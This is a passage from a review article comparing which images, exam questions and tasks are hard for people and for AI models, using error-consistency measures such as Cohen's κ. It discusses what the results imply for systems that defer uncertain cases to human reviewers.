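The limit on κ explains some of this. Improving a network narrows the gap in accuracy if the network is less accurate than people, but widens it if the network is already more accurate. The limit is unlikely to fully explain the result for Noisy Student, though. If people were right on 72% of the images and the network on 83%, κ could be as high as 0.69. The maximum would be lower for distortions on which the accuracies differed more, but 0.169 is far below 0.69.

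Which images a network gets wrong seems to depend more on its training data than on its design. On line drawings, κ was 0.68 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have different designs but were trained on the same photographs. It was 0.10 between two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on images with altered textures. A measurement of shared difficulty for one model may therefore not hold after its developers retrain it on different data, even if its design stays the same.

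### How many answers a reliable κ needs

None of the κ values above came with a margin of error for the individual network. Klein and colleagues calculated such margins by drawing repeated random samples from the answers and recomputing κ each time. Even with 400 answers per judge, the 95% interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and networks reported in the 2021 experiments. A single condition in those experiments, such as one level of noise, had 160 to 640 images.

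Klein and colleagues applied the method to the 2021 data and confirmed the main result, that people's errors were more consistent with one another's than with any network's. The networks' ranking was much less certain, because each network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. The difference between 0.237 and 0.252 in the table therefore does not show that BiT-M errs more like people than SWSL does. Klein and colleagues found the same problem in Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour. A version of CLIP had the highest κ there, but any of the top ten could have been second.

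They recommend collecting at least 1,000 answers per judge, on images hard enough to keep accuracy near 75% and no higher than 90%. To compare several networks with people, they suggest using images that people get right half the time. For such images, κ equals the rate of copying described in the previous section, however accurate each network is.

An interval of 0.2 is very wide for deferral. If we knew only that κ lay between 0.2 and 0.4 in the radiology example, the radiologist could be correcting anywhere from 41% to 63% of the model's errors. A real study of 400 scans would leave even more uncertainty, because the interval widens when both judges are usually right.

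Small samples also tend to make κ too low when accuracy is very high. By chance, some samples will contain no errors from one of the judges, and κ is then zero regardless of how much difficulty the two judges share. A hospital that tested an excellent model on only a few scans could therefore overestimate how many of the model's errors a radiologist would correct.

### Comparing scores instead of errors

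Qian and colleagues tried to measure shared difficulty independently of accuracy. They started from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of perceptual judgements. In this theory, someone deciding whether an image shows a car or a boat forms an internal score and answers according to which side of a cut-off it falls on. Scores close to the cut-off mean uncertainty. Their measure, the decision variable correlation, is the correlation between two observers' scores across images of the same category. It can be high even if one observer is much more accurate, and moving the cut-off does not change it.

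People's internal scores can't be observed directly, so Qian and colleagues used recordings from the visual cortex of two macaque monkeys that had looked at 3,200 images of objects in eight categories. For each pair of categories, the researchers found the weighted combination of neural activity that best separated the two and used its value for each image as the score. They got scores from 43 networks in the same way, using the activity in a late layer. To correct for noise, they divided each set of neurons or network units in half and checked how well the two halves agreed.

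The correlation averaged 0.29 between a network and a monkey and 0.57 between the two monkeys. The difference between biological and artificial vision therefore remains when accuracy does not directly affect the measure. Steyvers and colleagues used similar values for noisy photographs, 0.33 between a person and a network and 0.62 between two people, although the methods differ and two monkeys are a very small sample.

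Other results conflict with the earlier findings. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs had lower correlations with the monkeys, and networks trained on larger datasets averaged only 0.24. In the 2021 experiments, larger training sets were associated with a higher κ. Qian and colleagues suggest that the 2021 networks trained on large datasets were closer to people in accuracy on altered images, which allowed a higher κ.

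Qian and colleagues also question the very high κ between networks. The 2020 study averaged the probabilities of many narrow categories, which made the networks choose some of the 16 categories far too often. Networks that share this bias make the same errors, which raises their κ. When Qian and colleagues instead trained a new classifier on each network's internal activity, κ between networks fell substantially. On the images the monkeys had seen, κ averaged 0.23 between networks, 0.22 between monkeys and 0.13 between a network and a monkey. The last two values are much closer together than 0.331 and 0.068.

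Removing such biases makes sense for research on vision, but they matter in deferral, because a person who shares the model's tendency to say "dog" too often will repeat some of its errors. κ includes these shared errors, while the decision variable correlation leaves them out. But the correlation uses uncertainty as well as right and wrong answers, which brings it closer to the model confidence that a deferral rule relies on.

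### More recent models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured κ for newer models. *LAION-C* (2025), which introduces a set of distorted images designed for models trained on web-scale data, reports κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 across several model families. Only one person judged each image, so the study cannot compare these values with κ between people on the same images.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, reused the 17 sets of images from 2021. The highest κ until then was 0.31, for Imagen, a text-to-image model that researchers had adapted to classify images. One explanation was that learning to generate images leads to more human-like vision. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they shrank the input of a large, openly available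 version of CLIP to the same size, its κ rose from 0.28 to 0.35. Blurring the images instead raised it to 0.37, which halved the remaining gap between people and networks.

Their explanation is that people take in little fine detail during a 200-millisecond glimpse, and blurring removes the same detail for the network. Some of the difference between human and network errors in these experiments may therefore come from the short viewing time. A doctor who studies scans for several minutes each can use fine detail too, so the scans that are hard for the doctor might overlap more with those that are hard for a model than they would for someone who only glimpses them.

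The most recent study, *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), includes commercial models that also process text. It tested 45 models, 23 of them closed commercial ones, on 80 silhouettes and compared the results with the ten people's public answers. Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, but only four of those had a κ with people at least as high as the 0.489 between two people. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest κ, but given its margin of error, it may be no higher than the value for two people. The other thirty had a median κ of about 0.38, or 78% of the human value.

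A model's accuracy was a poor guide to how closely its errors matched people's. In 37% of the model pairs Athreya and Malladi compared, the more accurate model had the lower κ with people. CLIP was about as accurate as a person, and its κ with people was close to the κ between two people. SigLIP, a similar kind of model, was more accurate than people but shared few of their errors.

When a model defers to people, a person may correct a smaller share of its errors than of another person's, even if the model's errors are less like a person's. The title of the study suggests instead that accurate models would make good partners for people because they err differently. People were right on about 75% of the silhouettes in the original experiment. Suppose a model is right on 85% of them and its κ with people is 0.38. By the formula from the previous section, a person would then correct about 34%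 of the model's errors. If κ between two people is 0.489 and each is right on 75%, one would correct about 38% of the other's errors. The share is lower for the model because it has already solved many of the silhouettes that a second person could have helped with.

This calculation assumes the model's accuracy, so it is only a rough guide. A model that is right on 85% of 80 silhouettes makes 12 errors, so a few unusual images could change the result considerably. Silhouettes may also be especially likely to produce shared errors, since an outline can fit more than one object. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that current models' errors are still nearly independent of people's, as they were in 2020.

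### From brief glimpses to deferred cases

The experiments differ from deferral in several ways, which do not all bias the results in the same direction. The short viewing time makes people less accurate than they could be, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. More time would probably raise human accuracy on the images a model gets wrong. It could also raise κ, because it would remove errors caused by haste and leave those on ambiguous images. A person with more time might therefore be a better fallback despite sharing a larger proportion of their errors with the model.

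Participants in the 2021 experiments received €10 an hour or course credit and needed no specialist training. They were in a sense experienced at the task, since nearly every adult has spent years recognising cars and dogs. However, they saw only what the networks saw, so they had no extra information of the kind a doctor gets from knowing a patient's history.

The 2021 study could understate how much difficulty people and networks would share in a deferral system, which receives clear and noisy images together. The study calculates κ separately for each level of distortion and then averages the results. If noisy images are harder than clear ones for both people and networks, κ does not reflect this shared difficulty, because each calculation includes only images with the same amount of noise.

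Suppose half the images are clear and half are noisy. A person and a model are each right on 95% of the clear images and 55% of the noisy ones, and their errors are independent within each half. κ is zero for both halves, and so is the average. But across all the images, each is right 75% of the time and κ is 0.21. The person is right on only 59% of the images the model gets wrong, compared with 75% if κ were zero.

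The effect on deferral is even greater. If the model is less confident about noisy images, a threshold rule could send exactly those images to the person, who is right on 55% of them, no more than the model. A planner who relied on the person's average accuracy would expect deferral to raise accuracy on these images by 20 percentage points, but it would not raise it at all. A reader could not detect this from a study that reported an average κ of zero.

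The benchmark also leaves out conditions in which people were right less than 20% of the time. This makes sense for comparing strategies, because errors made by guessing contain little information. But a deferral system could well send people such images if the model's confidence on them is also low.

The κ values in these studies don't account for the model's confidence. The human answers from the 2021 experiments are public, so a closer test is possible. Researchers could run a current model on the same images, mix the levels of distortion, select the images on which the model is least confident, and calculate how often people were right on them.

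## Difficulty of ordinary photographs for crowds and classifiers

The laboratory experiments mostly used images that researchers had altered to make them hard. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that people's errors on such images overlap more with other people's errors than with models' errors. Ordinary photographs are easier, so a handful of people would make too few errors to study. Researchers instead show the photographs to a crowd and grade each one's difficulty by how many people got it wrong, how much they disagreed or how long they needed. An early example, *How hard can it be?* (2017), graded 11,540 photographs by how long people took to decide whether a given kind of object was present.

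### Fifty answers for each photograph

The small photographs with about 50 human labels each, mentioned in earlier sections, belong to the CIFAR-10H dataset. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, built it from the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. They collected 511,400 answers from 2,571 people recruited online, who each sorted 200 photographs. The photographs measure only 32 × 32 pixels. Peterson and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because people make so few errors on sharp photographs of distinct objects that 50 answers would reveal little.

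Even when a network and the crowd favoured the same one of the ten categories, the network's probabilities could show much more or much less certainty than the spread of people's answers. Networks trained on the human answers matched that spread more closely. They were also far less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right, which makes a confidence threshold better at catching errors.

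Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, correlated the entropy of people's answers for each photograph with the entropy of a network's probabilities. Entropy is high when several categories seem about equally likely. Of the six ways they tried of estimating a network's uncertainty, five gave correlations between 0.21 and 0.24 on CIFAR-10H, and between 0.30 and 0.35 on the noisy photographs that Steyvers and colleagues had used. On CIFAR-N, another crowd-labelled set of small photographs, all six correlations were close to zero.

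The correlations between human and model uncertainty are weak but statistically significant for CIFAR-10H and the noisy photographs, so Mendes and colleagues go too far in concluding that the two are uncorrelated. The correlations for the noisy photographs are probably also too low, because only four to six people judged each one, which gives a rough measure of disagreement. The small number of answers can't fully explain the result for CIFAR-N, which had about as many per photograph as the noisy photographs did.

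The correlation between the network's uncertainty and people's disagreement almost disappeared on the photographs that the crowd got right and the network got wrong, which are the errors that deferral is supposed to correct. It was at most 0.05 on CIFAR-10H and 0.10 on the noisy photographs. The weak correlation is partly due to how these photographs were selected, since people rarely disagree much about photographs that most of them get right.

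Training on human answers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.34 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.34 to 0.47 on the noisy photographs. Mendes and colleagues consider closer agreement desirable because it could reduce the cost of having people review uncertain predictions. But the model might then send people more of the photographs they are worst at classifying, which could cancel some of the benefit of its better confidence scores.

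### Photographs that take longer to recognise

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, graded photographs by how briefly people could see them and still identify the object. They selected 5,000 photographs of household objects, half from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet, a collection of pictures that people took at home for testing models. They cropped each photograph around the object and showed it to seven people at each of six durations: 17, 50, 100, 150 and 250 milliseconds, and 10 seconds. After each showing, a patterned image interrupted further visual processing, and the person chose one of 50 categories without a time limit.

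The minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which more than half the people answered correctly. In total, 2,647 people took part online, and after exclusions the data contained 200,382 answers about 4,771 photographs.

Most of the models that Mayo and colleagues tested were much less accurate on photographs that people needed longer to recognise. A ResNet-50 also learned these photographs later in training, and smaller changes to their pixels were enough to make it give a wrong answer.

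Mayo and colleagues also tested 12 people in a laboratory on 200 of the photographs. With ten seconds to look, the participants were nearly 100% accurate even on the hardest ones. People and models found many of the same photographs harder, but people needed only more time to get them right. A person who receives a deferred photograph can usually look at it for as long as necessary, so deferral would still provide nearly all of the expected gain.

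Deferring to people would probably work less well in practice. With ten seconds to view each image, online participants were about ten percentage points less accurate than those in the laboratory, and Mayo and colleagues suspect distraction. The task was also easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories for a whole photograph, because cropping removed clutter and the 50 categories were deliberately dissimilar.

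Larger models did not necessarily do better on the hard photographs. In most model families, larger versions narrowed the gap in accuracy between ImageNet and ObjectNet on easy photographs but hardly at all on hard ones. CLIP was the exception, improving on both easy and hard photographs. The study predates current models, so it doesn't show how many of these photographs would still be hard for them.

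### Photographs that nearly every network gets right or wrong

In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) graded the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs by the errors of 11 very different networks, including CLIP. For 46.0% of the photographs, which the researchers called trivial, at least 10 of the networks were right. For another 11.5%, which they called impossible, at least 10 were wrong. Most of the differences between networks could come only from the remaining 42.5%.

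The researchers had also compared 13 networks that differed in details such as their starting weights or the order of their training data. The networks averaged 69% accuracy, and all 13 failed on 14.3% of the photographs, or about 7,150. If all photographs had been equally hard and the networks' errors independent, we would expect all 13 to fail on less than one photograph in the set. A second network of this kind would therefore be a poor fallback for the first.

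Meding and colleagues tested whether people had a similar sense of difficulty by showing nine observers 149 pairs of photographs. Each pair contained one photograph that all the networks got right and one that they all got wrong, and the observers had to say which was easier for a network. They chose correctly 81.4% of the time on average, and the least accurate observer managed 72%. But the observers did not have to name the objects, and someone who sees that a half-hidden chair will confuse a network may still recognise the chair easily.

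Ratings of difficulty have the same limitation, because they measure how hard a photograph looks, and people may still recognise the object in a photograph that looks hard. *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (2025) compares a model's estimates of difficulty with people's ratings in six categories of photograph, such as balloons and speedboats. The correlations were between 0.63 and 0.80 for one judge and between 0.42 and 0.72 for another, much higher than the values of about 0.2 for uncertainty on CIFAR-10H.

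Agreement among models is also an imperfect guide to what people find hard. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026), the similarity between models' internal representations of an image was more closely related to the image's difficulty for models than to human measures such as recognisability.

### Pet breeds and the effect of averaging

When OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021, its developers compared it with people at identifying cat and dog breeds in photographs. The breeds that were hardest for CLIP also tended to be the hardest for people, but the comparison did not rank individual photographs. Five people judged each of 3,669 photographs, choosing one of 37 breeds or answering "I don't know". The developers then ordered the breeds by the probability that CLIP gave to the correct label and compared this order with human accuracy.

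People who had seen no examples of the breeds identified them correctly 53.7% of the time, while CLIP was right 93.5% of the time. One example photograph per breed raised human accuracy to 75.7%, with almost all of the improvement on photographs they had been unsure about. Much of their difficulty therefore came from lacking knowledge that a vet or a dog-show judge would have. Such experts might find different breeds hard, and they would be a better fallback than untrained people.

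Even if a person and a model find exactly the same breeds hard, they may fail on different photographs. Suppose each judges 100 photographs of three breeds, and their errors are independent within each breed.

| Breed | Person's errors | Model's errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| All | 60 | 60 | 14 |

Across the breeds, the correlation between the person's and the model's errors is 1, the highest possible value. But each makes 60 errors, only 14 of them on the same photographs, and κ is 0.04. The person is right on 77% of the photographs the model gets wrong, compared with 80% of all photographs. Averaging by breed removes the differences between photographs of the same breed, such as the animal's pose or the light.

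Averaging over many people can have the same effect. Suppose any given person or model has a 10% chance of misclassifying each photograph in one half of a set and a 30% chance for each in the other half. If thousands of people and thousands of models judge every photograph, both the human and the model error rates will be near 10% for photographs in the first half and 30% for those in the second, so the two rates will correlate almost perfectly. Yet κ between one person and one model is only 0.06, because whether either errs on a particular photograph still depends mostly on chance.

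*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* tested small networks that could spend more processing steps on some CIFAR-10 photographs than on others. The networks and the people in CIFAR-10H were similar by category, with both fastest on cars and slowest on deer, although people recognised horses quickly and the networks did not. For single photographs, the networks' processing time had a correlation of only 0.299 with people's response time and 0.156 with human disagreement. These figures already average over many people and several networks, so a single person and a single network would probably match even less closely.

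Peterson and colleagues' results also show that averaging human answers across a category loses information. They measured the mismatch between a network's probabilities and people's answers. For the network VGG, the mismatch was 0.54 after further training on single correct labels, 0.42 after training on the average human answers for each category, and 0.34 after training on the human answers for each photograph.

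How much a correlation between categories harms deferral depends on whether the model's low confidence picks out hard categories or individual errors. In the example with three breeds, suppose the model is least confident about breed C and defers all 100 of its photographs. The person and the model are each right on 70 of them, so deferral gains nothing, as with the noisy images in the previous section. If low confidence instead picked out the 60 photographs the model gets wrong across all three breeds, the person would correct 46 of them, which is 96% of the expected gain.

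### Wrong and ambiguous labels

If a photograph has the wrong reference label, a person and a model can both recognise the object and still be marked wrong. A few such labels can make independent errors look correlated. Suppose a person and a model judge 1,000 correctly labelled photographs. Each is right on 900, and their errors are independent, so they share ten errors and the person is right on 90 of the model's 100 errors. If 50 photographs with wrong labels are added and both give the true answer on all of them, they appear to share 60 errors. The person then appears to be right on only 60% of the model's errors (90 of 150), and κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, rises from zero to 0.30.

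The breeds that were hard for CLIP tended to be hard for people too. CLIP's developers suspected that this was partly because some photographs were mislabelled and others were unusual enough to be hard for both.

Label errors explain only some of the impossible photographs in ImageNet. Meding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of the validation photographs, or roughly 3,000, have wrong labels. Even if all of these were impossible photographs, they would account for only slightly more than half of the approximately 5,750 in that group. They also found that known label errors had only a small influence on the number of photographs that every network missed. However, they relied on an automatic search for candidate label errors, which can miss some.

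Ambiguity may matter more. Meding and colleagues asked eight people to describe 300 photographs, divided equally between trivial, impossible and intermediate ones. Networks averaged 64% accuracy on photographs with a clear main category and 37% on those without one. The pattern was the same with or without photographs that had known label errors. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so naming another object in the picture counts as an error. The ten categories on which one of their networks did worst include "screen" and "notebook computer", which can both describe the same photograph.

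Wrong and ambiguous labels probably affect measurements of deferral differently. A model will often be confident about a clear photograph with a wrong label, so a threshold rule leaves it with the model. The wrong label then inflates the measured overlap between model and human errors but has little effect on human accuracy on the deferred set. A photograph that shows both a screen and a keyboard is more likely to produce low confidence and be deferred to a person, whose measured accuracy will depend partly on which object the label names.

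### What is hard for both and what is hard only for the model

Photographs that are hard only for the model often show a familiar object in an unfamiliar way. In Mayo and colleagues' study, the photographs that people took longest to recognise tended to show unusual examples of an object, difficult lighting or partly hidden objects. Networks in Meding and colleagues' study averaged 61% on photographs that presented the object normally and 34% on those that presented it very oddly. An attentive person with several seconds to look should be a good fallback for many such photographs.

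People also tend to agree on photographs that divide networks. Meding and colleagues looked up 607 of their intermediate photographs in data from the 2021 laboratory experiments, in which four people had sorted them into 16 broad categories. All four gave the same answer on 513 of them, or 85%. This suggests that most of these photographs were not ambiguous to people choosing among broad categories, though the four may sometimes have agreed on a wrong answer.

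Photographs that are hard for both people and classifiers usually lack visual detail. A picture of 32 × 32 pixels may not show enough to distinguish a distant deer from a horse, and heavy noise can have the same effect. Looking for longer doesn't help much. Peterson and colleagues asked people to be quick but set no time limit, and people still disagreed about many photographs. A deferral system might solve some of these cases by giving the person the original full-size photograph, or a second photograph, instead of the small version the model received.

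Questions that need special knowledge, such as what breed a dog is, can also be hard for both a model and an untrained person. How hard they are for people depends more on who is asked than on the photograph.

Public collections probably contain too few photographs that are hard for people. Their makers often keep only photographs on which several annotators quickly agree, and Mayo and colleagues warn that this removes hard examples. They estimate that slightly under 90% of measured performance on ImageNet and ObjectNet comes from photographs that are easy for people. Pictures from a camera on a road or in a warehouse aren't filtered this way, so tests on these collections may underestimate how often a deferral system working on such pictures will send people ones that they can't identify either.

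## Exam questions, puzzles and professional tasks

Whether language models fail on the same questions as people depends largely on how researchers measure human difficulty. Some use a label, such as the school year in which pupils learn the material. Others measure how often graders disagree, how many people answer correctly or how long a skilled person takes.

### School grades, length and expert ratings

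Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated how hard questions are for language models from published test results. They used six datasets covering science, maths, general knowledge and reasoning, each with results from more than 4,000 models. Their method was the Rasch model, a standard formula from educational testing that gives each question a difficulty β and each test-taker an ability θ. Here the test-takers are language models, and the probability that one of them answers correctly is

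1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The more models miss a question, the higher its β.

Kordi and colleagues then checked whether questions with a high β also looked hard by human standards. They compared β with the length of the question and answer, the number of reasoning steps, the school grade and, for one set of science questions, experts' ratings of easy, medium or hard. Most datasets showed little or no positive rank correlation, which compares only the order of the questions. The highest values were 0.56 for answer length in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.49 for reasoning steps in GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems. Neither measure was a good general guide, since reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08 in MATH, and longer answers went with a lower β in MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge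 (−0.28).

Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a task hard for language models differs from what people consider hard. They may be right, but nobody in this comparison measured how often people got the questions wrong. Length and number of reasoning steps are only guesses about human difficulty, and Toborek and colleagues found that such features explained very little of people's disagreement. A school grade shows when pupils usually learn the material, but a chemist may answer questions for eight-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds equally well. Even the experts' ratings, which had a weak positive correlation with β, were only opinions about the questions.

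### Disagreement between graders

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored children's short written answers to ten test questions. Hardy measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences in score more than small ones. If models and people found the same questions hard to score, models would agree less with human graders on the questions where the graders agreed less with each other.

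Hardy found no reliable link between how consistently people scored a question and how hard it was for models. The estimated effect was 0.00 (95% interval −0.27 to 0.28), and models did worst on some of the questions that people scored most consistently. Models did worse on questions about the meaning of a text than on science questions. Hardy suspects that children's spelling is part of the problem, because a teacher can usually work out a word that a child has spelled by ear, while a model may not. A teacher would be a good fallback for such errors.

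However, the null result is weaker than the number 890 suggests, because the analysis had only ten questions, and so only ten levels of human agreement, to compare. The interval is consistent with a modest link in either direction. The analysis also compares whole questions, whereas a deferral system would pass individual answers to a teacher. Graders might agree on most answers to a question but split on a few borderline ones, and a model might score those same few wrongly. Burleigh compared individual decisions about students' explanations and did find lower model confidence where the raters split.

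### Exam questions with known success rates

Exam boards usually try out new questions on real candidates, so they know how many people answer each one correctly. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of data for four exams. One was the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), with 667 questions, each tried by more than 300 medical students. The others were a Cambridge test of English reading and the two parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. Li and colleagues gave the questions to 21 language models and used a statistical method, the Rasch model, to rank the questions by how hard they were for the language models.

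The rank correlation between difficulty for models and difficulty for students was 0.13 on the medical exam, about 0.3 on the two language tests and 0.39 on SAT maths. The medical figure is low partly because the models missed so few questions. On 75.6% of the questions, at least 19 of the 21 models were right, so the ranking of those questions depended on whether none, one or two models had failed.

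Models were still somewhat more likely to get a question wrong if it was among those that students found hardest. On the medical exam, nearly all the models solved 70.4% of the hardest third of questions, which implies that they solved about 78% of the rest. The difference was much larger on SAT maths, where they solved 32.2% of the hardest third and about 66% of the rest.

These models often solved questions that students missed, but they seldom failed as a group on questions that students found easy. Among the third of questions that students found easiest, none of the medical questions and 1.3% of the SAT maths questions were answered wrongly by most models. This makes it less likely that students could correct the models' errors, because the questions that many models got wrong tended not to be the ones students found easy.

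The correlations do not show how often students were right on the questions a particular model missed. Even on the hardest third of questions, students might be right more than half the time.

### Words that players find and models miss

The spelling puzzles in which models missed words such as "data" come from the Spelling Bee, a daily game in the *New York Times*. Players form words from seven letters and must use one particular letter in every word. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* compares how 10,000 players per puzzle and 39 model configurations did on 58 puzzles. A configuration is one model with particular settings, such as a limit on how much it can reason before answering. The rank correlation between the share of players who missed a word and the rate at which a model missed it ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across models.

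Human players found "data" about 91% of the time it was a valid answer, while the 39 model configurations found it about 6% of the time. The results for "loll", "acai" and "illicit" were similar. Thirty of the configurations were versions of Qwen3, which found few words of any kind, but the stronger models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, also usually missed "data". It was an answer in five puzzles, so their nine configurations had 45 chances to find it. All 39 configurations together found it only 12 times in 195 chances, so those nine missed it at least 33 times.

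Long words were harder for both people and models, but more so for models. Players' success rate was 69% on words of seven or more letters and about 1.3 times as high on four-letter words. For models, the success rate on four-letter words was from 1.5 to more than 71 times as high as on long words. Comparing only the order of difficulty would show word length as a shared difficulty, yet people would still be a good fallback for the long words that models miss.

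Players could use hints, such as a list of how many words began with each letter, so the 69% is probably higher than they could have achieved unaided. The puzzle also differs from deferral because a missing word has no confidence score, so a threshold rule could not send it to a person.

### Analogies and language tasks

*Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 18 problems. Each problem gives a story and asks which of two others is more analogous to it. In one, a teacher sets fire to the principal's office because the principal raised only his own salary. In the correct match, a sailor blows up the captain's cabin because only the captain gets a holiday. In the wrong match, the sailor attacks the cabin before the captain announces his holiday, so the attack is not revenge.

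People were right 84.7% of the time. Each model answered every problem 100 times with a plain prompt and 100 times with hints it had generated itself. Only one of the eight resulting correlations between human and model accuracy on the problems differed significantly from zero. It was 0.526, for GPT-4o-mini with the plain prompt.

The one significant correlation is weak evidence of shared difficulty. With eight independent tests, the chance that at least one would reach significance by luck is about one in three. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.80, because it rests on only 18 problems. The other seven results do not rule out shared difficulty, because so few problems cannot reliably reveal a modest correlation.

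*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a language benchmark, produced a similar figure, but for whole tasks rather than single items. People and nine language models sorted texts into categories, ranked search results and rated how similar two sentences were. Across 19 combinations of task and language, the rank correlation between human and model scores was 0.52. Like the comparison of pet breeds, this one averages over many items, so it does not show whether people and models failed on the same ones.

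Some of the correlation may also come from the scoring. The measure of success varied by kind of task, and some tasks had unclear reference labels. When people sorted sentences by emotion, they matched the labels only 45.8% of the time and often disagreed with each other. El Assadi and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous sentences and labels rather than a lack of ability, and the same ambiguity could lower a language model's score. Each task had only 20 to 50 items, and only one person did each task in languages other than English.

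### Tasks that take skilled people longer

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. Models available in early 2025 completed nearly all the tasks that took people less than four minutes, but fewer than 10% of those that took more than about four hours.

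METR summarises each model by its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

Working time is therefore clearly linked to model failure, but it doesn't measure how often human experts fail. A programmer can almost always succeed at building a tool that takes eight hours, and a radiologist can miss a tumour on a scan that takes a minute to read. METR's task lengths also come from successful attempts, so a task that half the professionals failed could have the same length as one that everybody completed.

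People may take longer on tasks that are hard for models and still get them right, as with the photographs in Mayo and colleagues' study. Skilled people may therefore be an excellent but expensive fallback for long tasks. Longer tasks offer more opportunities for mistakes, so human error probably rises with length too, but the times alone can't show by how much. To measure that, researchers would need to set a fixed time limit and record what share of skilled people complete each task, counting those who give up as failures.

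### Predicting what people find hard

A model can predict which questions people will get wrong without getting them wrong itself, just as a teacher can predict which sums a class will find hard. Exam boards would like models to make these predictions because testing new questions on students is slow and expensive. The predictions could also improve deferral, because a model could handle the cases a person is likely to get wrong instead of passing them on.

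Li and colleagues tested whether the same questions are hard for models and students, and whether models can predict which questions students find hard. For the second test, they showed each model a question with its correct answer and asked how hard students would find it. The table gives rank correlations between the models' predictions and the students' actual results.

| Exam | Shared difficulty (21 models) | Prediction (average model) | Prediction (GPT-4.1) | Prediction (GPT-5) |
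|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| SAT maths | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

In Li and colleagues' study, the predictions of a good predictor such as GPT-4.1 matched student difficulty better than a ranking based on models' errors did, but the average model's predictions did not. Their statement that errors match student difficulty even less well than predictions do is therefore true only for good predictors.

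Although the averages are similar, a model's predictions of how hard questions were for students revealed little about its own errors. Given one question that a model got wrong and one that it got right, the probability that it had rated the one it got wrong as harder for students was 56% on average and 67% for GPT-5, compared with 50% for random ratings. A rule that deferred the questions these models rated as hard for students would therefore catch few of the models' errors. Asking a model to play a weak student didn't make it struggle as students do either, and typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

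Newer models predict difficulty somewhat better on the medical exam. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) tested 12 models on 201 questions from the same USMLE collection. The rank correlation with the students' results was 0.44 for Claude Opus 5's predictions and 0.39 for GPT-5.6 Sol's. On 158 questions from the licensing exam for physician assistants, the figures were 0.49 and 0.42.

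Xiong and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 study several hundred questions of known difficulty and write guidelines for judging new ones. With these guidelines, all five commercial models ranked questions by difficulty less accurately on both exams, in some cases slightly and in others clearly. The guidelines still offer a possible reason why difficulty can differ between people and models. One hard question depended on knowing that Wilson disease, which causes copper to build up in the body, rules out a copper contraceptive coil. Few candidates may have learned this, but a model can answer easily if the fact was in its training data. The guidelines therefore include a warning against rating questions that test only recall as easy just because a language model can easily recall the fact.

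In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to label questions from a reading and writing test as easy, medium or hard. GPT-4.1's labels matched the known levels better than those of the newer GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 labelled none of the hard questions as hard, and GPT-5.4 labelled fewer than 5% of them correctly.

Much of this failure came from misjudging how hard the questions were overall, rather than from putting them in the wrong order. With default settings, the rank correlation was 0.50 for GPT-4.1, 0.46 for GPT-5 and 0.40 for GPT-5.4. The newer models could still partly distinguish harder questions from easier ones, but they treated nearly all of them as easy. ConvBERT, a much smaller language model that Wang and colleagues trained on about 1,000 questions with known difficulty, did better than all the GPT models.

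### Do better models share more human difficulty?

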